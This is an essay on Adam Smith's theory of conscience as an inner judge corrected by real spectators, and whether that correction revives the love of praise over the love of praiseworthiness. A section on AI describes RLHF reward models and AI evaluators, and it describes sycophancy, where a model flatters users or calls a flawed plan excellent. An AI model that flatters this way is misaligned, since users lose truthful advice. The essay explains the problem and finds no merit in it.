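# Whether correcting conscience by real judges brings back approval-seeking

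## What are the inner judge and the outer judge?

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith described conscience as an imagined spectator, impartial and well informed, whose view of our own conduct we try to take. Smith thought that this imagined judge grows lax or biased when a person is left alone with it, and that the presence of real people corrects it. He also thought that real people appeal to our wish for praise, while the imagined judge appeals to our wish to deserve it. This raises a difficulty, because the people who correct our conscience are the same people whose praise we are apt to want for its own sake.

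A doctor at the end of a long shift skips the notes from a patient's earlier visit and prescribes a drug that does nothing for his illness. The illness is mild, and he recovers within the week. His family writes to the hospital to thank her for her thoroughness, and the director reads the letter aloud at a staff meeting, but she knows that she did the job badly. Smith wrote that a person who gives this kind of praise "applauds not us, but another person", and he thought that it ought to mortify us more than any censure.

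So far her own judgment is better than the family's, since she has facts they lack. But suppose she relies on it alone for ten years. She gets used to excusing herself because she is tired, and she comes to accept work that a stranger would call careless. This is drift, in which an uncorrected judge gradually departs from what an impartial and informed spectator would say. An obvious remedy is to have colleagues review her cases and to use their verdicts as an anchor, an outside judgment she can correct her own against. Yet colleagues also admire people and promote them. If she starts to choose the treatments reviewers like over the ones her patients need, she is approval-seeking, which means choosing what will win approval even where it differs from what deserves approval. She can treat a reviewer's verdict as evidence about whether she acted well, or as a reward she wants for itself. Can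 she use the evidence without starting to work for the reward? Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem when they let one model grade another and check the grader against human opinion.

### How a person comes to have an inner judge

Smith's account starts with our judgments of other people. In *Of the Foundation of our Judgments concerning our own Sentiments and Conduct*, the third part of the book, he holds that we approve of someone's conduct when we imagine ourselves in their situation and find that we can share the feelings and motives behind it. He calls this sympathy. If we cannot share the motives, we disapprove. We judge ourselves the same way, but our own motives already look reasonable to us, so we have to step away from our own position and look at it with other people's eyes.

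Smith argues that nobody would think of doing this without having lived among others. He imagines a human being who grows up in complete solitude. Such a person could no more think about the beauty or deformity of his own mind than about that of his own face, because he has no mirror for either. He would have desires, joys and sorrows, but he would attend entirely to what caused them and scarcely ever think about the passions themselves. Society supplies the mirror, which "is placed in the countenance and behaviour of those he lives with". Their expressions show when they share his feelings and when those feelings repel them. Once he notices this, his passions cause further passions. He is glad that people approve of one desire and downcast that another disgusts them, and so he begins to examine his desires.

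We first see our conduct reflected in other people's faces, and Smith explains what happens next by comparing it with how we judge personal appearance. We get our first ideas of beauty from looking at others. Then we discover that they judge our looks too, and we go to a mirror to see whether they are right. In the same way, we begin by criticising other people's characters, find that they are equally frank about ours, and become anxious to know how far we deserve it. To find out, we imagine ourselves as spectators of our own behaviour and ask what effect it would have on us. "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons", Smith writes, an examiner who judges and an agent whose conduct is judged. The examiner is the inner judge, and the outer judge is any real person or public that praises or blames.

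From the second edition of 1761 until he rewrote the passage for the sixth, Smith also gave a practical reason for setting up the inner judge. Children at first try to please everybody, but they soon find that pleasing one person displeases another, and that even the fairest conduct will go against somebody's interests. To defend themselves against these biased judgments, they imagine a spectator with no particular tie to anyone involved. On this account, people form an inner judge because outer judges disagree, so a person surrounded by people who all applauded the same things would have much less use for one.

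The solitary human being is a thought experiment, and Smith offers no observation to support it. But his argument needs only a weaker premise, that people learn to see their conduct from outside by noticing how others react to it. His later steps also require that self-judgment keep what he calls a "secret reference" to the judgment of others. That judgment may be what others do think, what they would think under some condition, or what they ought to think. In the doctor's case, the family's letter records what they do think, but her conscience is concerned with what they would think after reading the chart. The reference to others troubled Smith's friend Gilbert Elliot, who asked whether virtue then depends on the crowd, according to AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020).

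### Love of praise and love of praiseworthiness

Smith distinguishes the love of praise, which is the desire for approval whether or not one deserves it, from the love of praiseworthiness, which is the desire to deserve approval whether or not anyone gives it. In his account, praise expresses how other people actually feel about our conduct, and praiseworthiness expresses "what naturally ought to be the sentiments of other people" about it. The matching aversions are the dread of blame and the dread of blameworthiness.

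Smith denies that the love of praiseworthiness comes wholly from the love of praise, though a reader may suspect that it does because both desires refer to the feelings of others. He argues that when we admire people for certain qualities, we want to be like them. Merely receiving the same admiration would not satisfy this wish, because we want to be admirable for the same things. To find out whether we are, we have to look at ourselves as an impartial spectator would. If real observers then see us in the same light, their approval confirms and strengthens our own. In such a case, the love of praise derives in large measure from the love of praiseworthiness, since the praise pleases us because it seems to prove that we are praiseworthy.

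Smith supports the distinction with cases that separate the two desires. A liar who entertains a company with made-up adventures enjoys their admiration only because he looks at himself as they see him and avoids looking at himself as he is. Someone who has acted well unobserved takes comfort in thinking how people would regard him if they knew. Smith also points to murderers who confessed although no one suspected them, submitting to reproach and punishment they could easily have avoided. He concludes that their horror at deserving hatred had overcome their fear of receiving it.

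Cases like these make a good argument that the desires are distinct, but they don't help much in telling which desire moves a person on an ordinary day, when good work is also thanked. Smith concedes that how far each desire influenced a man's action "may frequently be unknown even to himself", and must almost always be unknown to others. Observers then put the conduct down to vanity if they dislike him and to a love of what is honourable if they like him. We therefore can't find out whether real judges have turned a conscientious person into an approval-seeker just by asking them, or by watching them when they receive the praise they deserve.

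Smith explains why people have both desires by what each contributes to life in society. In his account, nature gave people an original wish to please. That wish alone would have made them want to appear fit for society, and so to fake virtue and hide vice. The wish to be what they approve of in others makes them anxious to actually be fit for it. Smith does not treat the love of praise as a fault in itself. He thinks that wanting praise one has earned is wanting justice, and that even a wise man may enjoy such praise. He condemns wanting or accepting praise where none is due, which he attributes to "the most contemptible vanity". The doctor would do nothing wrong in enjoying a letter about a case she had handled well.

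### The two tribunals

In the second chapter of Part III, Smith puts these distinctions in legal terms. He writes that God has made man the immediate judge of mankind, and that people naturally acknowledge this authority, since their neighbours' censure humbles them and applause elates them. But the neighbours are only a court of first instance, and anyone may appeal their sentence to the "much higher tribunal" of conscience. Smith calls the real public "the man without" and conscience "the man within". The man without has power over us only because we want "actual praise" and shrink from actual blame, while the man within has power only because we want to be praiseworthy and dread being blameworthy.

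In all of Smith's examples, people are entitled to overrule the public because they know something it does not. Others may applaud or reproach us for things we did not do, or for motives that did not influence us. Because we know they are mistaken, the inner judge can reduce the pride that false applause would produce or reassure us against a false charge. The doctor can set aside the family's letter for the same reason.

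The examples do not show the limit of her advantage. She can hardly be wrong about whether she read the notes, while the family can. She also knows more than anyone else about her usual standard of care, but she has the strongest motive to judge it kindly. Appeal to the inner judge is therefore safest when the outer judge has the facts wrong. It is much less safe when the dispute is about how good the conduct was, because an outsider may see that more clearly than she does. Smith's advice to seek out the company of strangers applies to this second kind of dispute.

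The inner judge, though the higher court, can also waver. When everyone around us condemns us loudly, Smith says, this imagined spectator gives his opinion in our favour "with fear and hesitation". His judgments may not change completely, but they become too unsteady to calm the mind. Smith compares him to the demigods of the poets, who are part immortal and part mortal, and says he shows his mortal side when the judgments of "ignorant and weak man" confound him.

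Earlier in the chapter, Smith gives two reasons why false blame shakes a person far more than false praise does. A person can disclaim undeserved credit and nobody will doubt him, but if he denies an accusation, he may convince no one. Also, hardly anybody knows perfectly what he is capable of doing, so the distrust of friends and neighbours strengthens a doubt he already has. Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom the authorities at Toulouse broke on the wheel for the supposed murder of his son. When the monk attending the execution urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk could really believe him guilty.

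For people in that position Smith allows one further appeal, to "the all-seeing Judge of the world", whom nothing can deceive and no outcry can sway. This divine judge has full knowledge, impartiality and firmness, which the other two judges have only separately or weakly. But the sufferer does not hear the verdict in this life. He has a "humble hope" of it, and must work out for himself what it would be. The appeal can therefore support someone whose conscience is right but under attack. Because it provides no new information, it cannot correct a conscience that has gone wrong, and Smith looks to real people for that correction.

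Smith's wording about the man without and the man within comes from the sixth edition, published in May 1790. His Advertisement to that edition, which AdamSmithWorks reprints, lists the first four chapters of Part III among the places he had altered most. In the second edition, he had written of an inferior and a superior tribunal, and said that the superior one derives its jurisdiction "in a great measure" from the authority of the inferior one, whose decisions it so often reverses. In 1790 he replaced that sentence with the claim that the two jurisdictions rest on different principles. He kept the chapter on the mirror, so he still held that people learn self-judgment from society, but he no longer said that conscience gets its authority from society.

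AdamSmithWorks reads the revised passage as a graded series of spectators, from a representative member of the community, through conscience, to a God-like spectator at the limit of moral imagination. This reading fits the ascending order of appeals, but it fits less well with Smith's contrast there between the "supposed impartial spectator" and "all the real spectators", who may be noisy, misinformed and unanimous. An outer judge consists of real people who praise or blame, whether or not they are impartial.

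### Judges of AI systems

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it may continue with a useful answer, a rude one or another question. To make useful answers more likely, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model using people's ratings of its answers.

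The ratings often take the form of comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. From many thousands of such choices developers build a reward model, a second program that takes a request x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). In the usual version the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂:

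P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that each will win half the time. When one leads by two points, the model predicts that answer will win about 88 times in 100. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The reward model then replaces the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty when the language model moves too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are least trustworthy on answers unlike any that the raters saw. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive, and training may require far more judgments than they could give.

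A reward model is one kind of AI evaluator, a model that scores another model's outputs for training or testing. Developers also use general-purpose language models as evaluators, giving them written criteria and asking for a grade. Either kind can be wrong in ways that its own scores do not reveal, so developers may run a human audit, in which people judge a sample of outputs and the developers compare those verdicts with the evaluator's scores. Where the two disagree, developers may rewrite the evaluator's criteria or retrain it on the new verdicts. The verdicts then serve as an anchor, much as the colleagues' reviews do for the doctor.

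One fault such training can produce is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure its user at the expense of truth or good advice. For example, a user asks for comments on a business plan whose cash-flow table contains a serious error. One answer points out the error and another calls the plan excellent. A user who has not noticed the error may sincerely rate the second answer higher. Like the family's letter to the hospital, that rating is honest praise from somebody who lacks the facts.

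In the parallel with Smith, the AI evaluator corresponds to the inner judge and the human raters to the outer judge. The evaluator learns from real people's reactions, stands in for them when they are absent, and may need them again when its judgments drift. Smith's distinction between praise and praiseworthiness also points to a possible problem. A reward model learns to predict which answers raters actually prefer, which is praise in Smith's terms. Developers hope that it will also track praiseworthiness, which it does to the extent that raters are informed and fair.

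The parallel is limited because Smith is describing desires, and a trained model need not want a high score from its evaluator. A person who loves praise thinks about how to get it and may seek it in situations he has never met before. The score is a number that an algorithm uses during training to adjust the model, and the model may contain no representation of it. Breeding roses for scent produces strongly scented roses without giving them any desire to please the gardener. Similarly, training that favours flattering answers can produce a model that flatters without desiring approval. Whether some artificial agents could have such a desire is a separate question, and it depends on how their designers build them.

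## Why would an inner judge need real people to correct it?

Smith thought that people lose their sense of proportion about themselves when they are alone. They overrate the favours they have done and the injuries they have suffered, and good or bad fortune affects them too strongly. They still have an inner judge, but he "requires often to be awakened and put in mind of his duty" by a real spectator.

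Smith uses his account of sympathy, in the first part of the book, to explain why a real person should succeed here when an imagined one fails. Suppose a man's business has failed and a visitor calls. The visitor tries to imagine the loss, but he feels it less than the man does because he keeps remembering that it isn't his own. The man knows this. He badly wants the visitor to share his feelings, and the visitor can do so only if the man lowers his grief to a level the visitor can reach. So he pictures his situation as the visitor sees it. The grief he feels from that position is weaker, and it eases his original grief. Smith insists that if the man has any self-control, he really does become calmer, rather than just appearing so.

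This corrects as well as comforts, because Smith considers a feeling proper when an impartial spectator could share it at the same strength. A man whose resentment has cooled to that level is closer to judging the injury correctly.

### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

Smith ranks companions by how much they calm us. We can tell a friend all the small details of a misfortune and expect him to sympathize. With an acquaintance we give only the general outline, and we compose ourselves more. We expect the least sympathy from strangers, and their company calms us most. A friend already shares some of our feeling, so we have less need to moderate it to match his. Smith concludes that we learn self-command most completely from the spectator who is likely to indulge us least.

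Smith finds the same pattern in childhood. A nurse or parent gives in to a small child's outcries and, for the sake of peace, restrains little except its anger. At school the child meets equals who have no such partiality. It wants their favour and fears their contempt, and soon finds that it must moderate all its passions to a level they will tolerate. Smith also remarks that the custom of his day was to keep strangers away from a grieving family for some time and admit only close relations and intimate friends. He thought this very indulgent to human weakness, and on his theory the company of strangers would do more to calm the family's grief.

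How long a visitor's calming effect lasts depends on the person. A weak man grows calm when the visitor enters, but soon returns to his own view of his troubles and tries to make the visitor's feelings match his by demanding more compassion. A somewhat firmer man keeps his composure through the visit, helped by the esteem he can see his visitors feel for him, but the effort tires him and he gives way as soon as they leave. A man with long training in the world behaves and feels almost the same alone as in company, because he has practised the impartial spectator's view so constantly that he "does not merely affect" the spectator's sentiments but adopts them. Even he must struggle in the first shock of a great loss, when he is aware of both his own view and the spectator's. On this account, real spectators train the inner judge, and a person who has had enough of this training depends on them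 less.

Smith bases his advice to people in adversity on this ranking. He says they should return to society as soon as they can and live among people who know or care nothing about their misfortune, rather than mourn alone or regulate their sorrow by the sympathy of intimate friends. They should not even avoid their enemies, whose malicious pleasure they can spoil by showing how little they are affected.

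Smith advises prosperous people not to confine themselves to their own house and friends, some of whom may be flatterers hoping to repair their own fortunes. He tells them to seek out people who do not depend on them and can value them only for their character and conduct. He particularly recommends their former superiors, who may resent finding them equals. The pride of these former superiors may make them intolerable, but a newly successful man who can win their favour by his unassuming manner may be satisfied that he is modest enough.

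The advice about former superiors treats their verdict as evidence, and their favour is better evidence than a flatterer's. Suppose a flatterer praises a rich man's manners 95 times in 100 whether the man is modest or arrogant. His praise then gives the man no information about which he is. Now suppose a former superior warms to him 40 times in 100 if he is modest and 5 times in 100 if he is arrogant. Her approval is eight times as likely if he is modest, so it is good evidence of modesty, even though she gives it less often than the flatterer.

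The advice about enemies works differently, because it concerns self-command. We can expect no indulgence from an enemy, which gives us a strong motive to control ourselves. But he is no more impartial than a flatterer, and his opinion of our conduct would be worth about as little. We therefore learn self-command and accurate self-judgment separately, and may need different people to teach us each. After a bad day on the ward, an evening among strangers might steady the doctor and stop her brooding over a colleague's rude remark, but it would not show her that she had grown careless with patients' notes. She needs somebody who can read the chart and has no stake in her reputation to show her that.

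### When the impartial spectator is far away

Directly after this advice, Smith describes how company can make a person's judgment worse. Our moral sentiments are most easily corrupted, he writes, when "the indulgent and partial spectator is at hand" and the impartial one is at a great distance. He gives two cases, war between nations and conflict between factions.

When two nations quarrel, the only impartial spectators are neutral nations, and they are almost out of sight. A citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hostility, so he can please them best by enraging the enemy. As a result, Smith says, breaking a treaty brings hardly any dishonour if it gains some advantage, and people admire an ambassador who dupes a foreign minister. A man too just to take an unfair advantage would be loved and esteemed in private life, but in dealings between nations his fellow citizens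 regard him as a fool who does not understand his business.

Smith thought that political and religious factions often behaved worse than hostile nations. Learned writers had seriously debated whether one must keep promises made to rebels or heretics, a question that he says even the most ferocious patriot never raised about foreign enemies. A few people keep their judgment in such times, but their candour makes both parties distrust them, so even one of the wisest people in the society may have almost no influence on it. Partisans even attribute their own prejudices to God. Smith makes God the final judge to whom a person can appeal, but a zealot who makes that appeal only confirms his own opinion, because he assumes that God shares it.

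The account of sympathy explains why the remedy fails here. The visitor calmed the bankrupt because the visitor's feelings were weaker than his. A fellow partisan is as angry as we are about the same thing, so we do not have to lower our anger to secure his agreement, and we may have to raise it. A larger audience does not help if everyone in it shares the passion, even if they are strangers to us. A wartime crowd of fellow citizens we have never met lacks the coolness for which Smith recommended strangers.

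Smith considers war and faction excellent schools for self-command, and he lists exposure to the injustice of faction among the experiences that may form a wise and just man. But he also thinks these conditions wear away humanity. A soldier whose duty sometimes requires him to refuse mercy learns, for his own ease, to make light of the suffering he causes. War and faction can therefore produce people with perfect self-command who seem hardened against both justice and humanity, so their composure doesn't prove that their judgment is sound. Smith does not explain why faction improves one person and corrupts another. Perhaps it depends on whether the person suffers a faction's hostility or enjoys its applause.

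Smith recommends only judges who do not share our passion, have nothing to gain from us and will not make allowances because they love us. Society forms the inner judge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* stresses that this judge can later enable a person to criticise that society. People who stay candid in a faction are examples, but Smith thinks there are very few of them, so an inner judge surrounded by partisans cannot usually be relied on to resist them.

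### Self-deceit and general rules

Smith opens his chapter on self-deceit by saying that our selfish passions can sometimes make the inner judge give a false report even when the real and impartial spectator is present. He thinks this happens both before we act and after.

Before we act, passion distorts our view of the situation. We may try to see it as an indifferent person would, but we manage this only for moments, and even then not quite fairly. Smith cites the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche's remark that every passion seems justified for as long as we feel it. Afterwards we are calm enough to judge fairly, but our opinion of our own character depends on how we judge our past conduct, so we turn away from the facts that would count against us. Sometimes we deliberately stir up the old resentment to make what we did look justified again, and we continue to be unjust merely because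 we were unjust before.

In *Self-Deceit and Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Sam Fleischacker argues that the first distortion comes with being an agent at all. Passion moves us to act, and trying to see past our passions is itself an action that needs some passion behind it, so we cannot get rid of the distortion and still do anything. His example is his wife, who knows she gets irritable before meals but, while hungry, usually insists that her surroundings really are annoying. On Fleischacker's reading, self-deceit does its harm mainly by protecting other motives, such as greed or cruelty. It hides them when we are about to act and then prevents the repentance that might have changed them.

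That explains how a standard can drift. When the doctor skips the notes, hurrying seems reasonable to her because the waiting room is crowded. In the evening she remembers the crowd and gives little thought to the notes. She finds nothing to regret, so she has no reason to act differently the following week, and she now has a precedent. Smith describes the single episode more fully than the slow lowering of a standard, but he does warn of something like that gradual change. In a passage that Fleischacker quotes, he says that a man who begins to make clever exceptions to the rules of justice, such as a thief who thinks it harmless to steal from the rich, may end up capable of anything.

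Smith uses the same facts against the theory that people perceive right and wrong through a special moral sense. He argues that such a sense should judge our own passions more accurately than other people's, because ours are nearer to it, but in fact we judge our own less accurately.

Smith's remedy for self-deceit is general rules, which don't require anyone to be watching when we act. When other people do things that shock us, we hear everybody around us express the same disgust. This convinces us that we see the actions rightly, and we resolve never to do the same. After many such cases we have a rule. Smith imagines a man so enraged by a slight provocation that his enemy's death would seem to him a small compensation. If he had never considered such a revenge before, he would judge it entirely just. But he has seen how horrible revenge looks when others take it and has long since made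 it a rule to abstain, so his reverence for the rule restrains him. He judged such revenge earlier, as a spectator, when his own anger was not involved.

A rule can guard against self-deceit only if the person does not reopen the question each time. Fleischacker says that rules work by preventing the case-by-case reasoning in which people can deceive themselves. Rules must also be definite, and Smith thought that only the rules of justice were exact enough to follow strictly, while those of gratitude, friendship or generosity have many exceptions. A rule to always read the earlier notes would protect the doctor better than a resolution to be thorough, since a tired person can easily decide that she has been thorough enough.

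Other people's reactions still help to form moral rules. AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* (2021) concludes that a desire for praise or an aversion to blame compels us to form them, not a concern with praiseworthiness. That seems too strong, because Smith's witness to a murder detests it before he has any rule, and the agreement of others only confirms what he already feels. The essay is more convincing when it observes that different societies may settle on different rules. A rule preserves the judgments that went into it, including the bad ones. Smith himself says that nations laid down the laws of war with very little regard to the plainest rules of justice, so that armies could burn the houses of innocent people in perfect conformity with those laws.

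### Drift and borrowed bias

An inner judge can therefore go wrong in two ways. One is drift, in which nobody checks it and its errors follow the person's own interests and excuses. The other is borrowed bias, which it picks up when the people checking it are themselves partial. Suppose the doctor works in a department where the staff pride themselves on seeing patients quickly and hardly anyone reads old notes. Her colleagues review her cases and find nothing wrong.

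Borrowed bias is probably harder to notice from the inside. A person who has drifted may be startled by the first outsider who looks at her work, but the doctor in the hurried department has colleagues who sincerely agree with her, which seems to prove her right. Ten more reviews by the same colleagues might catch a private lapse, such as a habit of prescribing whatever is quickest to explain, but each would also make her more confident that the old notes don't matter.

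## Does the correction bring the love of praise back?

Suppose the doctor finds better reviewers. They work at another hospital, they read every page of a chart, and they gain nothing by pleasing her. Their verdicts could cure both her private drift and the bias she borrowed from her own department. But she will also care what they think of her, and this raises a worry about her motives even if the reviewers are always right. The worry takes the form of a short argument:

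1. The inner judge needs correction by the verdicts of real people.
2. The verdicts of real people move us through the love of praise.
3. So the love of praise moves a conscience that real people have corrected.

Smith seems to accept both premises. He argues for the first when he advises people to return to company, and he supplies the second when he writes that the outer judge's jurisdiction rests "altogether" on our desire for actual praise and our aversion to actual blame. If the conclusion follows, his remedy replaces one fault with another. The doctor would read old notes because her reviewers approve, and would stop if they lost interest or changed their minds.

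The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "move". A verdict can change what a person believes about her conduct, or it can give her something she wants. Suppose a reviewer writes that a doctor should have stopped a drug two days earlier. If she takes the remark as evidence, it changes her opinion of how well she treated the patient. What she does next depends on her other desires. If she wants to deserve approval, she will stop the drug sooner next time, and the love of praiseworthiness will have moved her even though the information came from somebody else. If she takes the remark as a penalty, it hurts and she will want to avoid another, either by practising better medicine or by choosing which charts to send for review. The argument's first premise requires only that verdicts serve as evidence, while its second is true of verdicts as rewards and penalties, so the conclusion doesn't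 follow.

Smith makes the distinction with the example of a lawsuit. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his case, but even their unanimous decision "cannot give him any assurance that he was in the right". If he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed them. He bribed them because he also wanted to win. Smith thinks that, in the same way, if we valued praise only as proof that we deserved it, we would never try to get it unfairly, yet men "very much above the common level" have done so.

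A weaker form of the worry remains. The reviewer's letter gives the doctor both evidence and reward, and if she keeps opening such letters for the evidence, she may start opening them for the reward. Whether this happens is a psychological question, and experiments with informational feedback have some bearing on it.

### Elliot's objection

The argument also depends on conscience being able to disagree with the public. If it can't, praise and praiseworthiness always coincide, and it makes no difference which one a person loves. Gilbert Elliot raised this problem within months of the book's publication in 1759. His letter is lost, so scholars infer its contents from Smith's reply of 10 October that year and from the revisions Smith published in 1761.

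Raphael (2010), in *The virtue of TMS 1759*, takes Elliot to be concerned that basing moral judgment on social attitudes leaves no room for conscientious dissent from the majority. Brown (2007), in *The Impartial Spectator*, a review of Raphael's book of that name, states the objection by asking how the judgments of conscience would differ from those of actual spectators if conscience merely reflects their attitudes. Craig Smith (2016), in *Peer Review and the Development of the Impartial Spectator*, describes the objection as a charge of conventionalism, the view that nothing has moral value beyond what a society's current practice authorises.

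In his reply to Elliot, which AdamSmithWorks quotes, Smith said his new passages should confirm that our judgments of our own conduct always refer "to the sentiments of some other being". They should also show that "real magnanimity and conscious virtue can support itself under the disapprobation of all mankind". These claims are compatible because the "other being" can be imaginary. Conscience can refer to what an impartial and informed person would feel, so a doctor whose whole hospital condemns her can still reasonably believe that she acted well.

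This reply makes dissent possible, but it also makes conscience more likely to drift. Conscience must be able to work without real people to satisfy Elliot, yet it still needs their judgments to stay accurate. According to Brown, Raphael holds that Smith came over the years to trust "imagination more and society less". But imagination also flatters us. Sivertsen (2017), in *Love Redirected*, quotes a passage from the first edition in which Smith says conscience is not always a good mirror, because nothing else in the world is "such a smoother of wrinkles as is every man's imagination" when a man looks at his own character.

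Craig Smith doubts that the revisions fully answered Elliot. He argues that the impartial spectator knows only what the person imagining him knows. The spectator's one advantage over real spectators is access to that person's private thoughts and motives. He can therefore notice that the doctor deserves less praise than she received, but his ideas about what good treatment requires are the ones she learned from people around her.

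Smith's contemporary Adam Ferguson thought the theory circular. Klein (2018), in *Dissing The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, a collection of hostile criticism, reprints parts of a dialogue that Ferguson never published. In it, General Robert Clerk tells Smith that his book is "a Heap of absolute Nonsense". Clerk says that Smith set out to explain moral judgment by sympathy, but brings in a well-informed and impartial observer when sympathy misleads people. Clerk objects that such an observer is just a virtuous person, and that we have to know what virtue is before we can recognise one.

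Clerk's objection also applies to choosing an anchor. The doctor needs good judgment to pick good reviewers, and her judgment is what they are supposed to correct. But she does not need much of it. Without first deciding how well she treated the patient, she can find out whether a reviewer read the chart, whether he owes her a favour and whether he has ever criticised anyone. These checks would rule out many bad judges, but Clerk's objection still has some force because they would not help her choose between two informed and disinterested reviewers with different standards of care.

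### The appearance of virtue

Later critics attacked Smith's account of motive more directly. Dugald Stewart, who wrote the first life of Smith and taught moral philosophy at Edinburgh, summarised the theory as saying that we infer from our judgments of other people how our conduct will look to them, and adapt it to their feelings to obtain the pleasure of mutual sympathy. In lectures that Klein excerpts, Stewart acknowledged that this might explain "a man's assuming the appearance of virtue". He thought something like it was the real basis of good manners in polished society, but that the important concerns of life involved something more. Bonar (1926), in *"The Theory of Moral Sentiments," by Adam Smith, 1759*, quotes the same concession and notes that Stewart shared this view of manners with the poet and philosopher James Beattie. Thomas Reid, who succeeded Smith as professor at Glasgow,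 had complained in 1788 of an unnamed "ingenious author" who traced the virtues of self-government to a regard for other people's opinion. Reid thought that this put "the shadow of virtue in place of the substance", and Klein counts the remark among the attacks on Smith.

The English philosopher T. H. Green made a related charge against David Hume in 1874, having dismissed Smith only briefly in an earlier essay. According to Bonar, Green concluded that Hume's ethics could at best explain respectability, meaning the character of someone who hopes for no further advantage and merely "seeks to stand well with his neighbours".

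Green's respectable man is harder to detect than a hypocrite because he isn't pretending. All he wants from his neighbours is their good opinion, and he may never do anything they would condemn. A respectable doctor would read the old notes carefully or skip them depending on what everybody else in her department did, and she would be sincere either way. In a department where everybody reads them, nobody could distinguish her from a conscientious colleague until the people around her changed.

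By 1790 Smith had conceded part of this when he wrote that the wish to please would by itself produce only the affectation of virtue. He relied on the love of praiseworthiness to explain real virtue. Stewart still objected that when other people judge wrongly, Smith repeatedly tells us to follow the judgments they ought to have formed. Stewart took this as an admission that we have a standard of right and wrong in our own minds, with more authority than any wish for sympathy. Bonar is kinder but has a similar doubt. He finds moral sentiments in Smith that go "far beyond mere respectability", and thinks it hard to justify them in terms of sympathy.

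These critics show that Smith needs a motive other than the wish to please, but not that people lack one. Another of Stewart's complaints helps to answer the argument about correction. He accused Smith of confusing the means by which we correct our moral judgments with the principles from which those judgments arise. The means, he said, only give us "a just and fair view of circumstances", and we must still ask what obliges us to act on that view. If Stewart is right, reviewers can help the doctor see her case more accurately without becoming her reason for treating patients well. Stewart took that reason to be a sense of obligation that nobody could analyse further. Smith explains it by a desire, so he has to say where the desire comes from and whether contact with real judges can change it.

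### Poets and mathematicians

Smith answers the suspicion of vanity by treating praise as proof of praiseworthiness. He claims, for instance, that the love of praise derives largely from the love of praiseworthiness. But he claims this only of people who have already examined themselves as an impartial spectator would, so it does not cover someone who has never done so.

His other reply is more general. Smith writes that the agreement of other people matters to us "exactly in proportion as we ourselves are more or less uncertain" that our feelings are proper and our judgments accurate. He describes a man who acted on just anger at an injury to himself or a friend, and who now fears that he did real harm to somebody less guilty than he had supposed. Other people's approval is now "the most healing balsam" to him and their disapproval a poison. If he had been perfectly satisfied with his conduct,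 their opinion would often have mattered less. We treat evidence the same way, since a second opinion is worth most when we cannot decide and very little when we are sure. If the man wanted approval only for its own sake, his uncertainty should make no difference to how much he values it.

Smith finds the same pattern among writers and scientists. The beauty of a poem is a matter of such fine taste that a beginner can hardly be certain he has achieved it, so poets depend on the public's judgment and are easily hurt by it. Racine resolved to write no more for the stage after his *Phaedra* met with an indifferent reception, and he used to tell his son that the most trivial criticism had hurt him more than the highest praise had ever pleased him. Thomas Gray is said to have attempted no considerable work after someone parodied two of his odes. Mathematicians, who can prove their results, are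 often indifferent to how the public receives them. Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, whom Smith knew and thought the two greatest mathematicians of his time, never seemed uneasy when the public ignored some of their most valuable work. Smith had also heard that readers neglected Newton's *Principia* for several years, and he doubted that this had disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour.

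Smith thought this difference affected their morals. Mathematicians have little reason to form factions and generally support one another's reputations. Poets form cabals to promote their own members and run down their rivals, and Smith names Racine and Addison among the leaders of such cabals. His evidence includes two sets of biographies. Fontenelle, writing about the French academy of sciences, often had occasion to praise its members' simple manners, while d'Alembert, writing about the academy of poets and fine writers, seems to have had few such occasions.

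This evidence is thin, since it consists of two acquaintances, some hearsay and the impressions of two biographers. Newton is also a poor example, because he fought Leibniz for years over who had invented calculus. He had no doubt that it worked, but he wanted the credit. Someone certain of his merit no longer needs praise as evidence of it, but he may want praise as much as ever as a reward.

The poets present a more serious problem for Smith's reply. A poet who wanted only to know whether his verses were good would have no use for a cabal, because he would learn nothing from applause his friends had arranged. Smith recognises this and says that uncertainty about our merit, together with our anxiety to think well of it, should make us want to know other people's opinion but not to obtain a favourable one by intrigue. Yet in his account, the artists who were least certain of their merit were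 the ones who intrigued. Uncertainty leads people to seek evidence from outer judges, but it also makes a favourable verdict more tempting, whether or not it is honest.

Anyone who needs correction is in something like the poet's position, since a person who could prove that she had acted well would not need a reviewer. Some of the doctor's mistakes can be proved, as when a blood test shows that she gave too large a dose, and she can accept those corrections without caring who noticed the error. But no test can show whether she was patient enough with a frightened man. She has to rely on other people's impressions of her conduct, and their approval is then harder to separate from the fact it is supposed to prove.

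### Choosing between two judges

Smith's bribed judges suggest a way to tell the two motives apart, which is to see which judge a person chooses. Suppose that the doctor is completely unsure about a decision and gives it a probability of 0.5 of having been right. She may consult Judge A, who approves right acts 80% of the time and wrong acts 40% of the time. Or she may consult a flatterer, who approves 90% of the time in either case. If Judge A approves, the probability that she was right becomes

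(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

Of 100 such decisions, 50 are right and 50 are wrong. Judge A approves 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so his approval raises the probability that a decision is right from 0.5 to about 0.67. He disapproves of 10 right decisions and 30 wrong ones, so his disapproval lowers it to 0.25. The flatterer approves 45 right decisions and 45 wrong ones, so the probability stays at 0.5 whether he approves or disapproves.

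But the doctor would hear applause 60% of the time from Judge A and 90% of the time from the flatterer. She should choose A if she wants evidence, since the flatterer's verdict gives her none, and the flatterer if she wants applause as a reward and doesn't care who it comes from. If she knows these figures and still goes to the flatterer, she cannot claim that she wanted to find out whether she was right.

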